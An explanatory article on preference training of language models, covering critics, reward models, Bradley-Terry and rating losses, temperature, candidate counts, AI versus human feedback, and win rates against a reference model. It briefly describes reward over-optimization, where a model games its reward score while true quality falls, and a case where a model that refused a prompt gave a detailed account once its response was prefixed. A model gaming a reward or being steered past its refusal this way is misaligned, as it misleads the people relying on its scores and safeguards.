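# Comparing aligned language models with a reference model by ratings, rankings and reward scores

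## The pipeline from candidate response to comparison

Preference training improves a language model using judgments of its answers. People or other models rate several of its answers to the same prompt or pick the best one. Developers use these judgments to train a second model that scores answers, then use the scores to shift the language model toward answers that score higher. To find out whether this helped, they compare the new model's answers with another model's and count how often a judge prefers the new model's. The best-known version of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT.

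Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on text from the web. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preference training as one part of it. A newer part rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example on a mathematical problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, reports that developers often skip preference training when such a check is available. The pipeline is for requests such as advice, an explanation or a letter, where people can tell a better answer from a worse one but no program can check which is better.

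### One prompt through the stages

Before post-training, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act against internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer and then stop. Developers collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and train the model to predict those responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT. The result of supervised fine-tuning is the *starting model*, the model before preference training.

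Suppose someone now asks the starting model why the moon looks bigger near the horizon. The model draws each next word at random, with likelier words coming up more often, so two attempts at the same prompt can give two different answers:

- Response A: "It's an illusion. In photographs the moon is the same size near the horizon as high in the sky."
- Response B: "The thick air near the horizon acts like a magnifying glass."

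Responses A and B are *candidate responses*, answers that developers sample for the same prompt so that someone can rate or rank them. A is right, but many people would also accept B, which is wrong.

A *critic*, a person or model whose verdicts become training data, then reads the prompt and the candidates. The *protocol* is the form of verdict that developers ask for. They may ask for a *rating*, which scores each response on its own (6 out of 7 for A, 3 for B), or a *ranking*, which orders the responses (A is better than B, or, in some protocols, equal to it). The resulting record contains the prompt, the responses and the verdict. Developers need many such records. For example, the InstructGPT team collected rankings on 33,000 prompts.

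The *reward model* learns from those records. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that gives a single number instead of a next word, and training adjusts it until its numbers fit the critic's verdicts as closely as possible. Say that it ends up giving A a score of 1.4 and B a score of −0.2. Reward models trained on rankings mostly rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of a critic preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic function:

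$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference here is 1.6, so the reward model predicts that the critic would choose A with a probability of 0.83. The model can also score responses that no critic has read, which the next stage requires.

Developers can use the scores without changing the starting model. In *best-of-n* sampling, they draw n responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest score. If four responses to the moon question score 0.3, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.9, the user sees the one that scored 1.4. Alternatively, developers can train the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The system produced by either method is the *aligned model*.

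Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and developers keep track of how far. To simplify, let the starting model know only two answers to the moon question, giving A 60% of the time and B 40%, and let training shift this to 90% and 10%. The *KL divergence* measures the size of such a shift. It takes the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one, and averages these logarithms using the new probabilities:

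$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

A model that has not changed from the starting model has a divergence of zero. Developers usually subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, because the reward model learned mostly from the starting model's responses and its scores are less reliable for other kinds of text. If training optimizes the reward too strongly, *over-optimization* can occur, where the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses, judged separately, falls. For example, if a reward model had learned from response A only to give high scores to any mention of photographs, training with it would soon produce a language model that mentioned them everywhere.

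The final test leaves out the moon question because the reward model was already trained on a verdict about it. The developers take new prompts, say 200, one of which might ask why stars twinkle. For each prompt, they get one response from the aligned model and one from the *reference model*, the model chosen for comparison. A *judge*, a person or model whose verdicts decide the comparison, reads each pair without being told which model wrote which response. If the judge prefers the aligned model's response on 116 of the 200 prompts and calls no ties, the aligned model's *win rate* is 58%. If there are ties, the win rate also depends on how they are counted.

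Real projects repeat this process, and the aligned model from one round can supply candidate responses for the next. Ouyang and colleagues collected some of their comparisons on responses from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production pipelines as a continuing process in which developers keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the test prompts.

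### Where the procedure came from

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using a reward learned from human comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They had people pick the best of four passages from GPT-2, trained a reward model on those choices, and then trained GPT-2 against the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the method on larger models that summarized Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and supervised their labelers much more closely. Ouyang and colleagues then extended it to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers, such as brainstorming and rewriting, to produce InstructGPT.

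Models then began to replace people as critics, an approach Anthropic introduced in 2022 with Constitutional AI. Part of the appeal is the lower price. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid $750 for about 71,000 ratings and rankings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and ran the whole pipeline on them.

### Why there has to be a reference

An explanation of the moon illusion cannot be marked by counting right answers, as an arithmetic test can, and the numbers the pipeline generates do not provide a unit of quality either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, as Lambert points out, only differences between reward scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. The zero is therefore set by convention: Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its labelers'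 demonstrations. On such a scale, a score of 1.4 is 1.4 above the average for human-written responses, according to one particular reward model.

The meaning of a rating depends on the rater. When Bansal and colleagues had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo rate the same responses from 1 to 7, the people gave a large share of them a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so less than 5% of the time.

A comparison is easier for the judge, who only has to say which of two responses is better. If the reference model stays the same, developers can also rank many aligned models by their win rates against it without comparing every pair. Ouyang and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning only as their reference, because its performance was near the middle of the models they tested. A win rate means little unless the reference model is named. The largest InstructGPT model won 85%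 of its comparisons with plain GPT-3, but 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt to help it follow instructions.

### Three things called "reference"

Papers on this subject use the word "reference" for a text, for an opponent and for an anchor, sometimes all within a few pages.

A *reference answer*, usually written by a person, shows a grader what a good response looks like. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained on a grader's plain ratings scored 23.9% on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, while models trained on ratings made with a reference answer scored 31.7%.

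The judge reads the aligned model's responses alongside those of the reference model, or opponent. Leaderboards tend to call the opponent the baseline or, confusingly, the anchor.

During training, developers measure the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model, which the technical literature often calls the reference policy and writes as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is not used to judge responses. The term has the same meaning in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, stresses that the reference in DPO is a baseline for training and does not score answers.

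The term "reference model" can be confusing because the same model can be both the frozen copy that training is tied to and the opponent in comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues tied training to the original model and also measured progress by how often the tuned model beat it, so their starting model was also their reference model. Stiennon and colleagues tied training to a supervised model but used human-written summaries as the opponent. They report that one model beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size did so 43% of the time. It is clearer to call the frozen copy the "starting model" and keep "reference model" for the opponent.

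### The critic and the judge

Giving feedback for training and evaluating the trained model are separate jobs, but the same people often do both. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked candidate responses and carried out the main evaluations.

When the same person ranks the training responses and judges the final comparison, that person's mistakes can count in the aligned model's favor. Suppose the critic of the moon answers had believed the magnifying-glass explanation. The critic ranks B above A, the reward model learns to score that kind of answer highly, and the aligned model gives it more often. If the critic then judges the comparison, the aligned model wins, whereas a judge who knew some optics would have recorded a loss on the same pair of responses.

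Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labelers who had trained it, and they had reason to worry about their own summarizing models, which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred the results even to human-written summaries, possibly because some of them looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues later noted that the labelers considered these summaries good but the researchers considered them fairly poor, a disagreement that a win rate from the labelers alone would not have shown.

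If developers want to know whether training worked at all, the labelers who supplied the training data are the right judges, since training aimed to pass on their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves. They also told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when supplying training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

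As a check, the team hired a second set of labelers who had produced no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The team also split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the omitted group 69.6% of the time. So the models had probably not just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. However, comparing the two sets of labelers could not reveal a mistake that both shared, and both sets came from the same vendors.

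Overlap between training and evaluation feedback is more likely with AI critics, because one model can provide both for a few hundred dollars. Any bias it has then affects both the training data and the final verdict. Bansal and colleagues, whose critic was GPT-3.5-Turbo, guarded against this by also having people judge the results. In pairwise comparisons by these judges, who had supplied none of the training data, the starting model had a win rate of 33.9% against DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. Best-of-64 sampling with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings raised this to 45.1%.

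## How candidate responses are produced and judged

A critic can choose only among the responses it receives. If the candidates for a prompt are about equally good, developers learn little from the critic's choice about what makes a response better. They also can't tell from that choice whether any of the candidates is what the user wanted. Developers therefore have to decide how random the sampling should be, how many candidates to draw and which model should write them.

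### Temperature

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The *temperature* $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the tokens with the highest scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, three possible next words have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 96%, 3% and 0.4%, so five candidates would probably all continue with the same word. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so every candidate is identical.

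A higher temperature should give the critic responses that vary more in quality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *InCo-DPO* with Google's Gemma-2-9B. At each temperature, they sampled five responses per prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with DPO. (A larger model wrote the first four tokens of each response, for reasons explained below.) Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 left the average score almost unchanged but widened the gap between best and worst by about 9%. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one of its own. The length-adjusted win rate was 70.9% at a temperature of 0.5, 72.4% at 0.7 and 70.6% at 0.8. Wang and colleagues think that low temperatures gave pairs too similar to learn from, and that high ones gave responses too unlike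 the model's usual output. The differences are under two points, so chance may explain part of them.

More varied wording does not guarantee more varied content. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only ever writes secular replies, people comparing them cannot record a preference for the other kind. The paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries found wide differences within each country over which values people wanted responses to express. The researchers then sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models at a temperature of 1. On average, only 15% of the sets contained even one response that expressed traditional values, and lower temperatures did not consistently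 increase or decrease coverage. GPT-4o classified the responses by value, with an accuracy of 80–91% on responses whose values the researchers already knew.

Having one model write all four responses in a set at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values, raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%. Models trained on such sets also learned people's preferences about values much better than models trained on responses sampled separately from 21 models.

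### The number of candidates

Drawing more candidates tends to raise the highest reward score and lower the lowest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the two averages 2.3 standard deviations with five candidates and 5.5 with 200. The wider gap might make a clearer training example.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and trained each model with DPO on its best and worst responses. None of the four improved steadily as the number of responses rose, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got clearly worse.

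Xiao and colleagues picked seven of 200 responses to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results mostly came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than pairing the best with the worst. Pairing two good responses, one and two standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%. The pairs of best and worst responses were the easiest to fit during training, so they suspected overfitting.

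They recommend choosing the preferred response from all the candidates but the rejected one from only five. With this rule, extra candidates improved the results up to a point. They describe the lowest of the five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, although if scores are normally distributed, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below.

Five candidates per prompt is a common choice, and Wang and colleagues found that gains leveled off at around that number. The number can also vary by prompt. The algorithm in *BEACON* (2025) starts with three responses and decides as it goes whether to draw more, up to 16. It tended to draw fewer in later rounds of training. If all the candidates for a prompt get the same score, the prompt yields no pair and drops out of that round.

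### The starting model or a pool of others

When candidates come from the starting model, the critic sees that model's good and bad behavior, and training can then make the better behavior more frequent. But the candidates can be no better than what the model can write. A stronger model can supply better candidates, though they may look unlike anything the starting model would produce.

Wang and colleagues found that the better source of candidate responses depends on how much post-training the starting model has had. A lightly fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B did better with candidates from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B than with its own. Gemma-2-9B, which had already been through extensive post-training, did best with its own candidates, reaching a win rate of 68.4% on AlpacaEval 2. It reached 65.8% with candidates from Qwen2.5-72B, even though the reward model scored those higher than Gemma's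 own, and 57.2% with candidates from Athene-70B, another large model.

As a compromise, Wang and colleagues let the larger model write the first few tokens and the starting model finish the response. This gave 71.9%. When one prompt asked for a specific event, the starting model refused on its own but gave a detailed account when its response began with "A few years ago."

Drawing responses from models of very different strength gives the critic the widest range of quality to judge. To get this range, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected summaries from 13 models in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, from older summarization systems such as BART to GPT-4 Turbo. But this made many comparisons lopsided. When Llama3-70B rated the summaries on three qualities, the three older systems supplied 81% of the rejected summaries and 5% of the preferred ones. A model trained on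 such pairs may mostly learn to avoid the older systems' faults. A more detailed scoring method cut the older systems' share of rejections to 31%.

Some datasets use no critic to judge the responses. *DCRM* (2025) describes one type, in which the stronger model's response always counts as preferred.

### How many verdicts a prompt needs

Rating K candidates takes K judgments, while comparing every pair takes K(K−1)/2. Showing an AI critic each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

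| Candidates | Ratings | Comparisons | Comparisons in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Rating a large set of responses takes much less work than comparing every pair, though the higher-rated response does not always win a direct comparison. Labelers can avoid most of the extra work by ranking the responses, since a ranking of nine implies the results of all 36 comparisons. These results are not independent, however, because a labeler who misreads one response may get all eight of its comparisons wrong.

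Developers can also skip the less useful pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested several ways of choosing which pairs to compare. Their best method favors pairs whose outcome should be most informative. It borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results so far. The method did significantly better than the alternatives, including random pairing, when the budget allowed few comparisons.

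### Human critics: the InstructGPT labelers

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe how labelers ranked responses for InstructGPT. Labelers first saw one response at a time, rated its overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all four to nine responses to the prompt. The team encouraged labelers to tie responses of similar quality, and dropped tied pairs before training the reward model. With 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, the 33,000 training prompts would have given about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before ties were dropped.

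The written instructions, which changed over the project, defined the qualities labelers should look for. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly, and does not ramble. A truthful response adds no invented details to a summary and corrects a false premise instead of accepting it. A harmless response does not denigrate people or give bad real-world advice.

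Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict. For the final evaluation, labelers were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

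The team chose its labelers with a screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers measured how often these answers matched their own. Applicants also wrote responses to delicate prompts and named the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. In a voluntary survey with 19 replies, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

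Training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If each labeler independently picks the more popular response with the same probability, that probability is about 84%, so roughly one verdict in six goes against the majority. Careful selection does not seem to explain the agreement, since the second group of labelers, who took no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The rate is not low for this kind of work, since researchers on the earlier Reddit summarization project agreed 73% of the time when they compared summaries themselves.

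### AI critics

An AI critic is usually a general-purpose language model given a prompt that contains the user's request, one or more candidate responses, the criteria and the required answer format. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a prompt for comparing two responses. The critic must check whether each response does everything the user asked and gets its facts right, prefer brief responses unless the user wanted an explanation, and ignore the order of the two. It must reply with only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)."

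Researchers often ask a critic model to explain its reasoning before giving a judgment, but this does not always help. Across 11 open models, Shi and colleagues found 72.3% agreement with human labels using a basic prompt and 71.2% when the prompt also asked for reasoning. Those models date from 2024, before it became common to train models to reason at length.

Telling a model to ignore the order of the responses does not ensure that it will, so developers often ask about each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. If the critic prefers the correct explanation of the moon illusion in both orders, the developers record a win for that explanation. If it picks whichever explanation comes first, they record a tie. This keeps the critic's position bias out of the training data, but it doubles the number of queries and leaves fewer usable pairs.

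Ratings pose a different problem. A critic that answers in whole numbers from 1 to 7 will give many candidates the same score, and a tie gives no training pair. A finer score is available if developers can see the probability that the critic assigns to each number. They multiply each number by its probability and add up the results:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k \, p(k)$$

Suppose the critic assigns one response a 20% chance of scoring 5, a 50% chance of 6 and a 30% chance of 7, for an average of 6.1. For another response, the chances are 35%, 50% and 15%, for an average of 5.8. The most likely score is 6 for both, but the first response has the higher average.

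Which critic developers choose and how they question it can matter as much as these details. Song and colleagues measured how closely the scores from four setups matched people's scores, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Llama3-8B reached 0.36 when it gave each summary a single overall score. The larger Llama3-70B reached 0.47 with the same question, 0.59 when it scored faithfulness, completeness and conciseness separately, and 0.65 when it checked each summary sentence by sentence and counted how many key facts the summary covered.

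Song and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama3-8B on 92,000 pairs from each setup. Before this training, the model averaged 0.632 across the three qualities. Feedback from the small critic did not improve the average (0.628), even with that many pairs. The large critic's overall scores raised it to 0.662, and scoring the three qualities separately gave the same result, even though those scores matched human judgments better. The detailed checks raised it to 0.735. These results come from an automated evaluation of the same three qualities, so they may favor the critics that were asked about them.

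### Showing the critic a good answer

A critic that does not know why the moon looks bigger near the horizon could easily prefer a response that wrongly attributes this to magnification. A correct answer to compare with should help, and Shi and colleagues tested how much. They used five datasets in which people had picked the better of two responses. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer for most of the prompts, and 11 weaker models acted as critics. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs on which the critic picked the same response as the people, averaged over both orders of the two responses.

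Earlier methods only added the reference answer to the prompt, which gave an accuracy of 74.0% or 74.8%, depending on the method. The new prompt also instructed the critics to check facts against the reference, see how the reference meets the request, and mark down material that goes beyond it. This gave 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for the team's own prompt without a reference. The approach also helped when the critics rated responses one at a time, although their accuracy was lower, at 73.6%.

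Weak critics gained the most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% with the basic prompt to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose from 85.2% to only 85.9%. The quality of the reference matters too. In a comparison on four of the datasets, answers from the small model Tulu-2-7B raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B by 0.2 points. GPT-4o gained less than a point overall from its own reference answers. On a deliberately difficult dataset, it scored 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after people corrected them.

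The second half of the study used these critics for training, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as starting models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 prompts for about $40 in total. Each model first learned to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning. It then wrote five candidates per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and acted as its own critic. With the reference answer in view, it compared all ten pairs of candidates for each prompt, producing 600,000 verdicts. DPO then trained the model on the best and worst candidates.

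Shi and colleagues evaluated the results on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. In both, an OpenAI model judges the responses against those of a GPT-4 model.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 27.1% | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| Imitating reference answers | 53.9% | 42.2% | 48.8% | 56.5% |
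| Imitation, then own verdicts without a reference | 67.5% | 53.8% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, then own verdicts with a reference | 73.1% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Imitation, then scores from a separate reward model | 73.9% | 58.6% | 66.8% | 72.2% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek-V3 and from self-criticism of any kind. Showing the critic the reference answer added between 2.3 and 5.6 points. The smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error, which is about two points either way on each score. The method matched a specialized reward model without needing preference labels to train one. The benefit was clearest on coding and mathematics, where a reference answer can reveal a mistake. For Qwen, it was smaller on creative tasks, where many different responses can be good.

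The size of the gain from showing reference answers to the critic is hard to predict. When Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with reference answers from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, the gain was 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

### Human and AI feedback for the same money

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts the cost of a preference label at $0.0011 from GPT-4o and $0.67 from a human annotation service, so one human label costs as much as about 600 AI labels. Careful human work costs even more. Song and colleagues cite a project that spent more than $30,000 on detailed feedback for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, and an AI label less than a cent.

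Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels, which are cheaper, are consistent but more biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the probability that the AI critic prefers a response and the probability that a person does. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias.

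Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, while an AI critic picks the long one 80% of the time. In a sample of 100 human labels, costing $67, a majority would favor the short answer about 97% of the time. The same money would buy 60,000 AI labels, and a majority of those would almost certainly favor the long one. AI feedback should therefore work better where the critic mostly agrees with people and the main need is more examples, while human feedback should work better where their preferences differ. Lambert cautions that researchers have not fully established where AI feedback is the better choice.

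*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and synthetic preference data by spending a fixed budget on one or the other. A strong language model then judges the trained model's responses against reference responses. Splitting the budget between the two sources did not combine their strengths. The judge and the source of the synthetic data are both language models, so shared biases may favor the synthetic data.

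Mixing human and AI labels can still help if each source does the part it is better suited to. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Anthropic's first system with AI feedback used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with labels from GPT-4o and sends selected examples to people. On a dataset of conversations, reward models trained this way predicted human preferences 89.6% of the time, up from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone, although people labeled only 6% as many examples as the dataset contains. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people labeling 7% as many examples as the dataset contains. This test measures agreement with human labels, so it favors methods that use them. At the prices in *Balancing the Budget*, labeling 1,000 examples with GPT-4o and having people relabel 60 of them would cost about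 $41, compared with $670 for having people label all 1,000.

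## How a reward model learns from ratings and rankings

A language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, and its last layer uses them to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the standard design. The model reads the prompt and the response as one text and produces a list of numbers $h_1, \dots, h_d$ at the final token. The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

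$$r(x, y) = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_d w_d$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r$ is the score. Training adjusts the weights, and usually the rest of the model, to fit the critic's judgments.

You can't tell from a single reward score why a response received it. In an example from Huo and colleagues, someone asks what mitochondria do, and a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B gives 1.23 to a short, accurate answer and −0.92 to a long, less accurate one. It is unclear from the scores whether accuracy or brevity made the difference.

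Training works by lowering a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the verdicts. Ratings and rankings need different losses.

### The loss for rankings

The Bradley-Terry model turns a score difference into the probability of a critic's choice. Developers look for the scores that make the critic's actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each pair contributes

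$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one. If the preferred response scores 1.0 higher, the predicted probability of the critic's choice is 73%, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31.

| Score gap in favor of the preferred response | Predicted probability of the critic's choice | Loss |
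|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability. The strength is 0.73 for a pair with a gap of −1.0 but only 0.05 for a pair with a gap of 3.0, so the pairs that the model gets wrong affect training the most.

The gap that the model learns between two responses' scores depends on how consistently critics prefer one of them, which may have little to do with how much better it is. The total loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.0 if 73 of 100 critics prefer response A, and at about 2.9 if 95 do. Correcting one spelling mistake could lead 95 critics to prefer a response, even though the improvement is tiny.

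Most pairs get only one verdict, so the reward model can always lower the loss a little more by widening the gap between the two scores in favor of the response the critic preferred. This encourages it to memorize the training pairs. To limit this, developers usually go through the data only once. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained about 120 reward models with different settings for *RewardBench 2* and found that a second pass sometimes helped. They list the best model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, and eight of those models were trained on the data twice.

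### The loss for ratings

Developers first rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, they subtract 1 and divide by 6, so a rating of 5 becomes 0.67. The reward model's score can be any number, so the logistic function squashes it into the same range. The loss is the squared difference:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \left(\sigma(r) - \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{6}\right)^2$$

For a response rated 5, a score of 1.0 becomes 0.73 after squashing, which misses the target by 0.064 and gives a loss of 0.004. A score of −1.0 becomes 0.27 and gives a loss of 0.16. The loss is zero at a score of 0.69.

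When several critics rate the same response, the total loss is lowest when the model's score equals the average of their rescaled ratings. A response rated 7 and 3 therefore gets the same score as one rated 5 twice, even though the critics disagreed only about the first.

### What the losses leave out

The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the zero point can be different for every prompt. The best answer to a question about taxes, with a score of 0.9, is therefore not necessarily worse than an answer about the moon with a score of 1.4. The critic may have found both tax answers excellent and both moon answers poor, but a ranking does not record how good the answers were overall.

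This does not affect best-of-n sampling, which compares only responses to the same prompt. It matters if developers use one cutoff for all prompts, for example by keeping every response that scores above 1 as training data.

Information is also lost when raters judge two responses equally good. The formula is written for a winner and a loser, so developers usually drop tied pairs, as the InstructGPT team did. Nothing in the remaining data then stops the model from giving the two responses very different scores. Counting a tie as half a win for each response would keep the information, because the training loss would then be lowest when their scores are equal.

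Ratings keep a common scale across prompts, but critics use it differently. Suppose a generous critic would give the correct moon explanation a 7 and the wrong one a 5, while a strict critic would give them a 5 and a 3. Both prefer the correct explanation by two points. But if the strict critic rates only the correct one and the generous critic only the wrong one, both get a 5, and the reward model learns to score them equally.

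With random assignment, such accidents average out over many responses. Without it, the error can be systematic. For example, if the generous critic rates all the responses to medical prompts, the reward model learns to score medical answers higher. Developers can shift the ratings so that every critic has the same average, but this also removes a real difference if one critic received better responses.

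### Rankings of more than two responses

When critics rank several responses, developers usually break the ranking into pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that many academic projects keep only the best and worst responses. They argue that this can distort the critic's preferences or waste information, and they derive losses that use the critic's whole choice.

One of these losses rests on the multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to any number of options. The probability that a critic picks response $i$ as the best of a set $S$ is

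$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If four responses have scores of 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, the probability that the critic picks the first is 47%, and the loss for that choice is −ln 0.47, or 0.76. For a full ranking, the calculation removes the winner and repeats with the remaining responses. The second response has a 53% chance of being picked from the remaining three, and the third has a 62% chance of being picked over the fourth. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 15% for the whole order, a loss of 1.87. If the critic names only the top two, the calculation stops after two steps.

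Tang and Feng also use a Mallows model, which works with positions instead of score sizes. It assumes that there is one central order of the responses and that other orders become exponentially less likely the further they are from it. When the critic picks a single best response $w$, the loss becomes

$$L = -\ln \phi(x) \sum_{i \neq w} \sigma(r_i - r_w)$$

The sum is a smoothed count of the responses that score higher than the critic's choice. For the four responses above, it is 0.80. The factor $\phi(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for prompts on which critics tend to agree, so these prompts get more weight. With four responses, the sum cannot exceed 3, but the multinomial logit loss has no upper limit, so a single careless verdict can have a large effect on it.

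Both losses beat competitive pairwise methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Tang and Feng highlight the Mallows version's strong results. Tang and Feng trained the language models directly, as DPO does, without a separate reward model. The formulas would also work for a reward model, because they represent each response only by its score, but these experiments do not measure how much a reward model would improve.

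### How developers test reward models

The standard test of a reward model uses response pairs that were not in its training data. *Accuracy* is the share of these pairs on which the preferred response gets the higher score. If the labels come from individual people, accuracy cannot get close to 100%, because people often disagree, as the InstructGPT labelers did.

Benchmarks avoid part of this problem by using pairs with a clear right answer. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public leaderboard based on prompts that each have one preferred and one rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, RewardBench 2, is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score the one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Malik and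 colleagues checked that the prompts did not overlap with 20 common tests of language models.

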